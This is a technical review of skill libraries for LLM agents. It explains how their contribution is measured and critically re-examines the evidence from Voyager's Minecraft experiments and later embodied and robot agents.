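# Skill libraries for LLM agents: evidence from Voyager onward on when they help with long tasks

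## What a skill library is and how its contribution is measured

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures, called skills, that an AI agent can search and load. Each skill serves a class of tasks, such as merging invoices or making a tool in a video game, and consists of code, written instructions or both. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built an early skill library by saving the programs it wrote. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 skills in community collections. It is far less certain how much these libraries, rather than everything else that comes with them, contribute to agents' success.

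In this field, an agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by acting, observing the result and deciding what to do next. The step-by-step record of one attempt is called a trajectory. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, returns their output and selects what goes into the model's context, which is the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are harnesses. Some papers, including *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), use "agent" for the model and the harness together. This report separates the two because a skill reaches the model only through the harness.

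### The life of one skill

Suppose a company asks an agent every month to merge invoice spreadsheets from thirty suppliers into one ledger. On its first attempt, the agent reads 03/04 as 3 April, but that supplier writes the month first, so some totals land in the wrong month. A verifier (the test or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) rejects the ledger. On the second attempt, the agent works out whether the day or month comes first by searching each file's dates for a number above 12, which must be a day, and the ledger passes. The model then writes the procedure down as a skill with a name (merge-invoices), a sentence on when to use it, the steps, a short script that converts the dates, and a final check that the ledger's total matches the sum of the files. The harness tests this candidate skill on two past months whose correct totals the company knows, and saves it in the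 library folder after both come out right.

Six weeks later, somebody asks for a summary of the hotel bills from a conference. The harness shows the model the name and description of every skill in the folder. The model picks merge-invoices, opens the full text and runs the script, so it doesn't have to solve the date problem again. In the autumn, one supplier starts to write refunds in brackets. The script skips them, so the totals come out too high. The agent repairs the script, checks it by rerunning the two old months and keeps the previous version in case the repair goes wrong. A year later, the company buys accounting software that imports invoices directly, and an administrator deletes the skill so that the model can't pick it by mistake.

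Surveys divide a skill's life cycle into slightly different stages. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven: discovery, practice, distillation, storage, retrieval and composition, execution, and evaluation with updating. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) lists eight and puts the most emphasis on admitting candidate skills to the library, because a model can easily generate plausible skills and only the check at this step keeps poor ones out. Many real libraries skip most of these stages. A folder of instructions that people wrote once and never revise still counts as a skill library, but a static one.

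### What separates a skill from a tool, a prompt or a fact

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the test for whether the skill applies to the current situation and goal, π is the policy that picks the next action, T is the test for whether the skill has finished, successfully or not, and R is the interface (the name, inputs and outputs) through which an agent or another skill can call it. In the invoice example, C is the sentence on when to use the skill, π is the steps and the script, and T is the comparison of totals. The first three parts come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. There, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an "option" as a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping condition. In their example, the option of opening a door is available only where there is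 a door and ends when the door is open.

The policy may be code, prose or, as in merge-invoices, some of both. A code skill is a function or program that the agent runs or calls from other programs. It does the same thing every time and people can test it directly, but it works only where the same software environment exists. A written skill consists mainly of text instructions, often in a file called SKILL.md with optional scripts beside it. Any model can read it, but the model has to interpret and follow the text, so people usually test a written skill by checking whether tasks go better with it.

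*SkillAlign* (2026) distinguishes a tool, which supplies an operation such as searching the web or writing a file, from a skill, which adds the knowledge of when and how to use it. Li points out that the same Python function is a tool when an outside supplier provides it and a skill when the agent proposes it, revises it from experience and maintains it. An ordinary prompt is written for one occasion and has no rule for when it applies. Document retrieval supplies facts, and a stored trajectory records what happened once, whereas a skill describes how to act. Training changes the model's weights, which makes the result hard to inspect and ties it to that model. Some researchers call small trained add-ons to a model "skills", but people cannot open and correct those as they can a file.

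### Why the benefit should show on long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of finishing a 20-step task in which every step must succeed. If a skill raises the rate per step to 97%, that chance rises to about 54% (0.97^20). The skill adds 7 percentage points on a single step and 42 over 20 steps. With these two rates, the gain peaks at around 17 steps, and at 100 steps the agent finishes about 5% of the time with the skill and practically never without it. A code skill can also help by shortening the task. If one call that works 90% of the time replaces eight of the 20 steps, 13 steps remain, and success roughly doubles to 25% with no improvement in any single step.

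This arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that one error ruins the task for good. Some evidence suggests this is roughly true. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted results on 170 tasks from the evaluation group METR about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under that model, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord limited the finding to that set of tasks. He also found that people's success fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, perhaps because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes, although combining results from people of different ability would have the same effect.

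Other measurements depart from the formula in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independence would predict 33%. The paper's average over ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives (a rough check, since averaging before taking the power distorts it). Errors also lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 that eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a "useful null model", which seems about right.

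Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a clean run picks up an error with probability 3% at each step, and a run that contains an error fails permanently with probability 5% at each step. If the agent never recovers, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If it repairs an existing error with probability 25% per step, about six in ten survive. So a skill can help either by preventing errors or by exposing them in time for the agent to repair them, as the invoice skill does by comparing totals. An agent that already repairs its own mistakes therefore has less to gain from a library. A mistake in a skill also recurs wherever the agent uses that skill, so the resulting errors are far from independent.

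Recent agents can recover from errors, but less reliably as tasks grow. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. After a failed check, the agents fixed the problem within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. The best model, Grok 4.6, completed 90.0% of the smallest tasks and 52.4% of the largest. Every agent had skill documents and scripts available throughout, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the skills contributed, only that having them did not stop the decline.

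### The five conditions and what they isolate

The basic measure is skill lift, an agent's success rate with skills minus its success rate without them, in percentage points. Studies differ in where the skills come from and in what the agent without skills receives.

| Condition | What the agent has | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No library | The task and the usual harness and tools | The baseline for skill lift |
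| Expert-written skills | Skills that people wrote or curated | Against no library: the value of good procedures from outside |
| Cold-start skills | Skills a model wrote before attempting any task | Against no library: the value of writing down what the model already knows |
| Experience-derived skills | Skills a model wrote from the record of earlier attempts | Against no library: experience and its distillation, combined |
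| Raw-experience control | Past trajectories, or past context and feedback, but no distilled skills | Against experience-derived skills: the distillation alone |

Lift depends on how much room an agent has to improve. In *SkillsBench*, expert-written skills raised the score of the open model GLM 5.1 from 32.7% to 58.4%, a lift of 25.7 points, and that of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 46.8% to 66.5%, a lift of 19.7 points. The benchmark therefore also reports normalized gain, the lift divided by the share of tasks the agent failed without skills. The two agents' normalized gains are almost equal, at 38.1% and 37.0%.

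A lift below zero, called negative transfer, means the agent does worse with the skill than without it. An average can hide these losses. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models using skills written by five models, on five kinds of task. The skills helped on average, but 25% of the combinations showed negative transfer. Some of those losses were under one point, too small to distinguish from chance with three runs each, so the 25% is better treated as a warning that skills can do harm than as a precise rate.

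An expert-written skill can also inflate the result by containing the answer, so Li and colleagues rejected skills that held file names, expected outputs or commands from the solution of a test task. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Their lift therefore applies to work where skills matter, and would probably be smaller on a random sample of office work. An earlier version of the paper acknowledged that skills lengthen the context and that no control run gave the agent the same amount of irrelevant text.

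When skills come from an agent's own experience, the agent may be tested on tasks it has already practised. To avoid this, Huang, Xu and colleagues split the tasks in half, let the agent attempt one half, had a model distil those trajectories into a skill, and measured lift on the other half. But the agent might have done as well by rereading its old attempts, which a raw-experience control can test in two ways. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets both agents keep their earlier context and feedback but allows only one to maintain skills as well, which tests what skills add to experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent the full trajectories and the other only a written summary, which tests whether skills can replace experience. A tie in the first design means the skills added no benefit, whereas a tie in the second means they did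 the same job in less text, which may well be worth having.

The most common kind of result, in which a new system with a skill library beats an older one without, doesn't isolate the library's contribution. The new system usually also has a planner, a verifier, extra attempts or a newer model, any of which may explain the improvement. Changing the harness alone can change the score. With identical skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.8% of the *SkillsBench* tasks in Google's own harness and 52.8% in OpenHands. Li declines to rank systems across papers because the model, tools, context budget and evaluator often change together.

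An ablation, which removes the library and keeps the rest of the system, gives a better estimate of the library's contribution. It can still overstate that contribution, because an agent whose prompts and routines assume stored skills may do worse without them than an agent designed to work without a library. Also, an agent that practises on fifty tasks to fill its library receives fifty verdicts from a verifier. If the comparison agent never saw those verdicts, the measured improvement includes any benefit from that feedback.

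## Voyager: a library of code skills in Minecraft, 2023

Minecraft is a video game in which the player gathers materials in a large, randomly generated world and turns them into tools. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. The game sets no final goal, so the player has to decide what to try next. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that makes these choices without human help and saves the programs that work, so that later programs can call them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, traces the skill library in its field back to Minecraft.

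Voyager beat the other agents in the paper by wide margins. The skill library accounts for only a small part of this advantage, and the rest comes from the parts of the system that choose tasks, repair code and check results.

### From a proposed task to a stored program

Voyager plays Minecraft through text and code, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. The harness gives the model a text description of the character's situation (inventory, equipment, position, time of day, health and the kinds of block within 32 blocks), and the model writes a JavaScript program in response. The program controls the character through Mineflayer, an open-source API for Minecraft bots. Wang, Xie and colleagues wrote eight functions on top of Mineflayer. One of them, mineBlock, finds the requested blocks nearby, walks to them and digs them out. Others craft, smelt, fight, explore or move things in and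 out of chests. These functions are tools rather than skills, because people wrote them and the agent never revises them, but they already handle much of the gameplay.

OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes tasks, writes the programs and, as the "critic", judges the results, with a separate prompt for each role. The cheaper GPT-3.5 writes supporting text.

Each cycle begins with the automatic curriculum, which proposes a task. GPT-4 receives a text description of the character's situation, the tasks completed and failed, and an instruction to discover as many different things as possible without attempting anything too hard yet. It replies with one short task, such as mining three logs. In a desert it can propose collecting sand or cactus before iron. The prompt rules out building, placing, planting and trading because the text description wouldn't reliably show whether such a task had succeeded, so the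 library fills up with skills whose effects show in the inventory.

The harness then searches the library. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving the task, and another model turns that suggestion and recent game messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The harness compares this embedding with those of all the stored skill descriptions and copies the code of the five closest skills into GPT-4's prompt. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

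GPT-4 writes a program and the harness runs it in the game, which produces two kinds of feedback. The program's functions post messages in the game's chat, for example that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots, and the JavaScript interpreter reports errors. In one published case, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe". The interpreter reported that no such item existed, and GPT-4's next version made a wooden axe from acacia planks.

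After each run, the critic receives the task and the character's state and judges whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the critic adds advice. In one example in its prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the inventory holds planks, sticks and a crafting table but no pickaxe. The correct response is to mark the task as failed and add a reminder that the recipe takes three planks and two sticks. The prompt for the next round includes the critic's advice, the chat messages, the errors and the results of a new search of the library. After four failed rounds, the harness moves the task to the list of failures, and the curriculum may propose it again later.

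If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and the harness stores the program under the embedding of that description. The stored skill has no success test, and when a later program calls it, the critic checks only the new task.

### How one skill calls another

The prompt for writing code tells GPT-4: "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." One of the skills that Wang, Xie and colleagues published, craftWoodenPlanks, shows how this works. In outline:

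```
craftWoodenPlanks:
    log = the first kind of log found in the inventory
    if there is no log:
        run mineWoodLog
    planks = the kind of plank that matches log
    craft four planks
```

The function mineWoodLog isn't one of the eight the researchers wrote, so it is evidently a skill Voyager had learned earlier. Similarly, a published skill for smelting iron calls another that makes a furnace, and a skill for catching fish calls another that makes a fishing rod. A single call can therefore start a long series of actions, which is how a code skill shortens a task.

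As published, craftWoodenPlanks fails when the inventory has no log and it has to call mineWoodLog. It checks for a log only once, at the start, so its log variable stays empty even after mineWoodLog has fetched one. No kind of plank matches the empty variable, and the program tries to craft an item without a name. Running it again works because the inventory now contains a log.

Such a program can get past the critic for two reasons. The critic judges the character's state at the end, not the code, so it can pass a function that has only run with a log already in the inventory. The harness also doesn't reset the world between rounds of repair, so a program can succeed in the third round with materials left over from the first two. Voyager then stores it as if it could do the whole job alone.

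The published skills are also narrower than the generic, reusable functions Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write. For example, mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0 and catchFiveFishSafely have their quantities fixed in the code, and the skill for smelting five pieces of iron doesn't check that the character has any iron or coal. So a Voyager skill is closer to a record of one successful attempt than to a procedure distilled from several. It can still be useful, because GPT-4 sees the code of the retrieved skills and can copy and adapt it instead of calling the skill.

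### What the library added in the first world

In the main experiment, each method had three runs, and each agent had 160 prompting iterations. An iteration is one round of writing and running code. No language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang, Xie and colleagues adapted three general methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds self-criticism to ReAct, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into sub-goals. All three received the goal of exploring the world and getting as many items as possible.

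Voyager found 63 different items on average and travelled 2.3 times as far as its rivals. The 2023 paper reports that it found 3.3 times as many items as they did, while the abstract of the journal version (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts that ratio at 3.1. The 2023 appendix lists 63, 58 and 67 items for Voyager's three runs and 11, 22 and 25 for AutoGPT's, a ratio of 3.2, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Reflexion found five items in every run, and ReAct found between two and four.

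These comparisons do little to isolate the library's effect, because all three rivals also lacked Voyager's curriculum, and two had no critic. Comparing Voyager with a version that lacks only the library is more informative. According to the appendix, GPT-4 receives no retrieved skills when it writes code in that version. The curriculum, the critic, the rounds of repair and the eight hand-written functions stay in place.

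The table shows the average number of iterations each agent took to make its first tool of each material. The last two columns show AutoGPT's figure divided by Voyager's.

| Tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager with library | Speed-up without library | Speed-up with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 ± 72 | 7 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Stone | 94 ± 72 | 9 ± 4 | 11 ± 2 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
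| Iron | 135 ± 103 | 29 ± 11 | 21 ± 7 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Diamond | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 102 (1 of 3 runs) | | |

The paper's abstract states that Voyager reaches milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That figure is for wooden tools, which took AutoGPT 92 iterations and Voyager 6. Without the library, Voyager took 7 iterations, which is 13.1 times faster than AutoGPT. The library therefore accounts for only one of the 86 iterations saved. It could hardly have saved more, since it holds a handful of skills at most by the sixth iteration.

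The figure for AutoGPT is uncertain. Its average is 92 and its standard deviation, if that is what the ± denotes, is 72. The appendix's list of items for one AutoGPT run also contains no tools, although according to the tool results AutoGPT obtained wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs. The two sets of results may come from different runs.

Voyager took two more iterations to reach stone tools with the library than without it. It reached iron tools eight iterations sooner with the library, but that difference is about the standard error one would expect from three runs with that much spread. Only one run in the experiment reached diamond, and it had the library. If the library made no difference, there would still be a 50% chance that the one successful run among these six had it.

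Still, the results follow the order that would be expected if the library helps more as tasks get deeper. It makes no clear difference for wood and stone, and may help for iron and diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues also report that without the library, the number of items found tends to level off late in the run. That fits the argument that skills should matter most on long tasks, but eight iterations and one lucky run are weak evidence for it.

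### The curriculum and the critic

Changing other parts of Voyager reduced the number of items it found by much more. When the harness picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the number fell by 93%, to about four, as many as ReAct found in its better runs. Tasks picked at random often required tools the character didn't yet have. A human-designed curriculum of ten fixed steps, from logs to a diamond, also did worse than the automatic one. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

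Without the critic, the number of items fell by 73%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* takes this as a sign that the test for admitting skills affects what an agent learns to reuse. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate admission, because the critic also decides when to move on to another task and writes the advice for the next round. Without it, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even one it had solved at the first attempt, so 160 iterations covered only 40 tasks. An experiment on admission alone would keep the critic's verdicts and advice during the rounds but store every program, whatever the verdict.

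Voyager's critic is also less exact than later accounts suggest. Jiang and colleagues argue that skills a model wrote itself worked well in Voyager, but not in some other settings, because the game allows a deterministic check. The inventory is an exact record, but a language model reads it and decides whether the task succeeded. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the critic sometimes gets this wrong, for example by not recognising spider string as proof that the character has beaten a spider. The check was still fairly reliable, probably because the curriculum avoids tasks whose result doesn't appear in the text.

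### Unseen tasks in a new world

The second experiment tests whether skills from one world help in another. Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world and set four tasks that it hadn't practised: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with at most 50 iterations per attempt. For Voyager and AutoGPT, GPT-4 first split the task into sub-goals, which replaced the curriculum.

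The researchers also gave AutoGPT the library that Voyager had built. The table shows the average number of iterations in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Task | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without library | Voyager with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 39 (1 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 30 (1 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
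| Lava bucket | none (0 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 30 (2 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| All tasks | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT without the library solved none of the tasks. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and all 12 with it, a skill lift of 8 percentage points. This was the largest lift the experiment could have found, given how well Voyager did without the library. A stricter limit would have shown a larger lift, because at 25 iterations instead of 50, Voyager without the library would probably have failed most of its attempts.

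The library's effect is clearer in the time taken. Voyager was faster with the library on all four tasks, averaging 19 iterations with it and about 30 without it, a reduction of roughly a third. For the compass, the gap of eight iterations is several times what chance would produce with such small spreads (± 2 and ± 3), but the gap for the lava bucket is small enough to be due to chance. For the diamond pickaxe, the averages are 19 iterations with the library and 36 without it, but the second figure leaves out an attempt that ran out of time, so the true gap is wider.

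Those savings depended on earlier practice. If the library took a full run of 160 iterations to build and saves about 11 iterations per task, the agent has to solve around 15 new tasks to make up for the iterations used to build it. The agent was also exploring during that run, so the practice wasn't only for the library. Still, an experiment with twelve attempts that doesn't count the practice can't show whether a library saves iterations overall.

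AutoGPT, which had taken no part in building the library, solved 0 of 12 attempts without it and 4 of 12 with it. If the library had made no difference and four of the 24 attempts were going to succeed anyway, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance that all four were attempts with the library. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the library is a "plug-and-play asset" that other methods can use, which overstates the result somewhat. AutoGPT with the library still succeeded much less often than Voyager without it, with 4 successes against 11, and it was no faster when it did succeed.

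The critic probably explains most of that gap. In this experiment, both agents worked from sub-goals GPT-4 had written and received error messages and feedback from the game. But AutoGPT had no critic, and counted a sub-goal as finished whenever the code ran without an error. An agent that starts smelting before it has any iron will fail however good its smelting skill is. Reflexion had the critic but no sub-goals, and it solved nothing either.

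Anyone can repeat this kind of test, since the researchers released their code and several learned libraries. In the instructions published with the code under the MineDojo name, the user points a new agent at a folder of stored skills, has GPT-4 split the task into sub-goals, and runs them. According to the instructions, the split is sometimes illogical, and they suggest redoing it if the sub-goals look wrong. Redoing it adds a little human judgement that an iteration count doesn't include.

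### How far the results carry

Three runs per condition are too few to measure anything but large effects. The effects of the curriculum and the critic are large enough to trust. The library's effect on speed in a new world is probably real, because it appears in four tasks, but its effect on whether the agent succeeds could be zero or substantial.

The paper counts iterations, not money or tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). Each iteration with the library has a longer prompt, because it includes the code of up to five skills, so a third fewer iterations doesn't mean a third lower cost. Wang, Xie and colleagues list Voyager's overall cost as a limitation, since GPT-4 was 15 times as expensive as GPT-3.5.

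Voyager's Minecraft setup also makes mistakes recoverable. If the character dies, it comes back to life nearby with its inventory, and if a task fails, the curriculum can propose it again. One error therefore doesn't ruin the run, so a small gain in success per step doesn't compound over twenty steps as much as it otherwise would. In such a setting a library mostly saves time, which is what the experiments found. Where mistakes are final, both the skills and their bugs might affect success more.

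The programming interface makes Minecraft much easier. A human player has to spot iron ore, aim and dig, whereas Voyager calls a function that finds blocks by name within 32 blocks. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and they presented it as a test of lifelong learning, not of perception or motor control. Voyager also started with eight good functions, so the measured benefit of the library is what it adds to them. If Voyager had started with only low-level controls, its first skills would have been harder to write and probably more valuable to keep. Voyager couldn't see what it built, so it needed a person to act as critic or split the job into steps when it made a house or a portal.

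All of these results come from one model family. GPT-4 already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and the paper describes a game wiki as optional even for GPT-3.5. This may be why Voyager did so well without its library. If the agent lost its program for making a furnace, GPT-4 could write another one. A library should help more in an environment where the model has less knowledge, although the Minecraft experiments can't test that.

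With a weaker model, Voyager can barely start to fill the library, because the model often can't write even the first working program. *MindForge* (2024) replaced GPT-4 in Voyager with open-weight models (which anybody can download and run), including Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and tested them on two of the game's simplest tasks, collecting a block of dirt and a block of wood. GPT-4 succeeded every time. On dirt, the weaker models' success rates ranged from 4% to 37.5%. Some of their programs were faulty, and others followed from false beliefs about the game, such as the idea that digging dirt requires a particular tool. However, a second version of GPT-4, released three months after the one in the main experiments, performed about the same as the first.

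Voyager's published algorithm has a step that adds a skill to the library but none that removes, merges or repairs one. If a stored skill fails inside a later program, GPT-4 may write around it, but the faulty version stays in the library and can come up in later searches. The name of one published skill, smeltFiveRawIronV2, suggests a second attempt at the same function. This does little harm in a run of 160 iterations, because the library can't hold more than 160 skills and the search returns the right one among its top five almost every time. The paper doesn't test a larger library.

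Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, came closer to such a test by running an adapted Voyager with the newer model GPT-5.4-mini in Crafter, a simpler survival game modelled on Minecraft. Voyager practised for 200 episodes, and they repeated the experiment three times. The library grew until it no longer fitted in the model's context, after which the learning step changed nothing. Every method in the study, including Voyager, averaged below 30% of the game's 22 achievements by the end.

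In a comparison by Huang, Wang and colleagues, the functions that Voyager wrote seldom built on one another. Voyager's library contained 0.05% of the possible calls between functions, compared with 14.9% for the researchers' own system, which rewrites its skills as it goes. This measure tends to give large libraries low scores, because the number of possible calls grows with the square of the number of functions, and Voyager's longest chain of calls was still 5.7 functions deep on average. But Voyager also kept writing new functions for particular encounters and copied the same fighting routine into each, when one shared function would have done. Its advantage over an agent that learned nothing held up when the game had few zombies and collapsed when there were many.

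This test did not fully reproduce the 2023 system. Crafter starts every episode in a new world, and the researchers didn't let the agent retry a failed program, so Voyager lost the rounds of repair that had helped it so much in Minecraft. That change is less likely to explain the duplicated fighting routines, because nothing in the original design prompts GPT-4 to review the library and combine overlapping skills, and the prompt for writing code includes at most five skills at a time.

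## Embodied agents after Voyager, 2023 to 2026

Voyager's library saved time but made little difference to whether the agent succeeded, perhaps because GPT-4 could rewrite any program it lacked. Later work tested skill libraries for embodied agents, which act in a simulated or physical world, in harder settings with smaller models, deeper tasks and robot arms. Until 2025, researchers mostly changed what the model could look up rather than the model itself. Some 2026 systems train the model and build the library together, which raises the question of what a library still adds once the model has learned the tasks.

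### Reusing plans that worked

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came out in the same month as Voyager and describes an agent that stores plans instead of programs. Given a goal such as a diamond, a language model splits it into a tree of sub-goals, using crafting recipes and pages from the Minecraft Wiki. For each sub-goal, the model lists actions such as exploring, mining and crafting, and scripts written by the researchers carry them out. When the agent reaches a goal, the harness stores the whole list of actions. After several successes, the model summarises the essential steps into one reference plan, effectively a written skill learned from experience, which the harness adds to the prompt for similar goals.

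To see what each part contributed, Zhu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and ran 40 games of up to ten minutes with each version. The table shows how often the agent obtained three of the items on the way.

| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting goals into sub-goals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus feedback on failed actions | 77.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
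| The same, plus recipes and wiki pages | 100% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus memory of plans | 100% | 95.0% | 67.5% |

The agent already obtained stone pickaxes in every game, so the memory couldn't improve that result. It added 37.5 points for iron pickaxes and 32.5 for diamonds, far more than chance would explain with 40 games. That fits the expectation that a library helps most on long tasks. However, the researchers tested the agent on goals it had practised, so the experiment shows that stored plans help an agent repeat a success but doesn't show whether they help with unfamiliar goals. No version kept the raw lists of actions without summarising them, so the value of the summary is unknown.

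A plan that worked in one place may be useless in another. A player can make a bed from sheep's wool or spiders' string, and the better choice depends on which animal is nearby. The agent in *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) therefore stores each successful plan with its task and the situation in which it made the plan, including an image of the scene. Given a new task, the model first reasons backwards to the items it needs, such as the book, diamonds and obsidian for an enchanting table. The harness then finds stored plans for these items and ranks them by how closely their scenes resemble the present one.

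JARVIS-1 plays from screen images and uses a separately trained controller for the mouse and keyboard, although the game environment carries out crafting and smelting directly. Several copies of the agent practised in parallel and wrote to a shared memory, which held 425 successful trajectories after four rounds. The agent started with no memory, and its success rate rose for every key item as the memory grew. The researchers didn't retrain the model between rounds, so the memory explains the rise, which they present as a trend across memory sizes rather than as a single gain.

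Wang and colleagues' more prominent comparison, between JARVIS-1 and DEPS, is less informative because the two agents differ in more than memory. JARVIS-1 succeeded on diamond tasks 8.99% of the time, and DEPS, an earlier planning agent without a memory, 2.42%. Wang and colleagues also found that the controller often failed to carry out the short instructions in the plan, which limits how much better stored plans can help.

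### A prepared library for a smaller model

Voyager depends on a model strong enough to write the first skills. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving the agent a prepared library of 40 primitive skills, such as planting seeds in the nearest farmland, and 183 compositional skills that call them. The agent chooses a sub-goal, the harness finds the skills whose descriptions match it best, and the model picks one to run instead of writing its own code.

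The compositional skills check their own prerequisites, which Voyager's often failed to do. If the character has no iron pickaxe, the skill for mining a diamond calls the skill for crafting the pickaxe, which calls others in turn, for a chain of 13 skills. One call replaces a plan that the model in Ghost in the Minecraft had to write. The library obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs and within fifteen minutes in all of them.

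When Liu and colleagues removed the library, their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could hardly write a program that ran. This is a much larger effect than in Voyager, but removing the library also changed the task from choosing from a short list to writing code, which small models also failed to do in the MindForge experiments. A prepared library can evidently stand in for coding ability that the model lacks. Liu and colleagues also describe their agent's performance as comparable to Voyager with GPT-4, but they never ran that version, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars per experiment. They compared their agent with Voyager running on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

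The model's own knowledge affected results even when the skill library stayed the same. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on more than 390,000 questions and answers drawn from the Minecraft Wiki, then asked the original and fine-tuned models to choose and craft equipment for fights. Against a single zombie, spider or skeleton, the original model won four of eight fights with each type of enemy, and the fine-tuned model won all eight. Against three zombies at once, each model won one of eight.

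A stronger model doesn't always improve a system with a skill library. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) kept Voyager's library, replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o, and added screenshots so that the model could build things and inspect them. Before adding the screenshots, Smyth and Suglia tested GPT-4o on Voyager's original resource-gathering tasks. It took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the original experiments, perhaps because Voyager's designers had written the prompts for GPT-4.

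With the screenshots and new prompts, the agent built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations, which the text-only Voyager could not do. In a separate test on five structures, from a pole to a pyramid, it succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts. The critic counted 20 because it accepted two faulty pyramids. In ordinary play, skills accepted by mistake would enter the library. Smyth and Suglia ran no version without the library, so their results can't show what it contributed.

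### Turning robot programs into functions

*Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) provided the best early test of whether distilled skills help an agent more than the experience they were distilled from. In it, GPT-3.5 writes Python programs that make a simulated robot arm move blocks and bowls on a table. The agent starts with functions for moving the arm, working the gripper and locating objects from a description. It then learns in cycles, each with a "wake" and a "sleep" phase.

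In the wake phase, a teacher supplies a few demonstrations and hints, and the model proposes tasks that vary or combine them. For each task, it writes one program to do the job and another to check the result against the simulator's exact record of where everything is. Successful programs go into a memory, and the harness retrieves examples from it for later prompts.

In the sleep phase, the harness groups programs that differ only in names and constants, and the model turns each group into a function. For instance, programs that put a red block in a blue bowl and a green block in a yellow bowl would become one function that takes a block and a bowl. The agent then repeats the practice tasks with the new functions. An old example goes back into memory, rewritten to use those functions, only if the agent fails at its task.

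The researchers tested four versions on combinations of tasks that the agent hadn't seen, with ten trials per instruction and three sets of demonstrations.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in a fixed prompt | 65.1% |
| Functions written from the demonstrations alone, without practice | 51.3% |
| Practice and retrieval of past programs, without new functions | 80.6% |
| Practice, retrieval and new functions | 88.1% |

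The last figure looks slightly too high, since the four results behind it average 86.1%. With either figure, practising and retrieving past programs adds about 15 points, and turning those programs into functions adds another 5 to 8. The version without new functions is a raw-experience control, so the additional 5 to 8 points are the benefit of distillation. This benefit comes entirely from the two later groups of tasks. The agent succeeded on 94.0% of single-object tasks with functions and 78.4% without, and on 70.2% of long rearrangements with functions and 64.0% without. The functions also cut the space needed to store the examples about eightfold.

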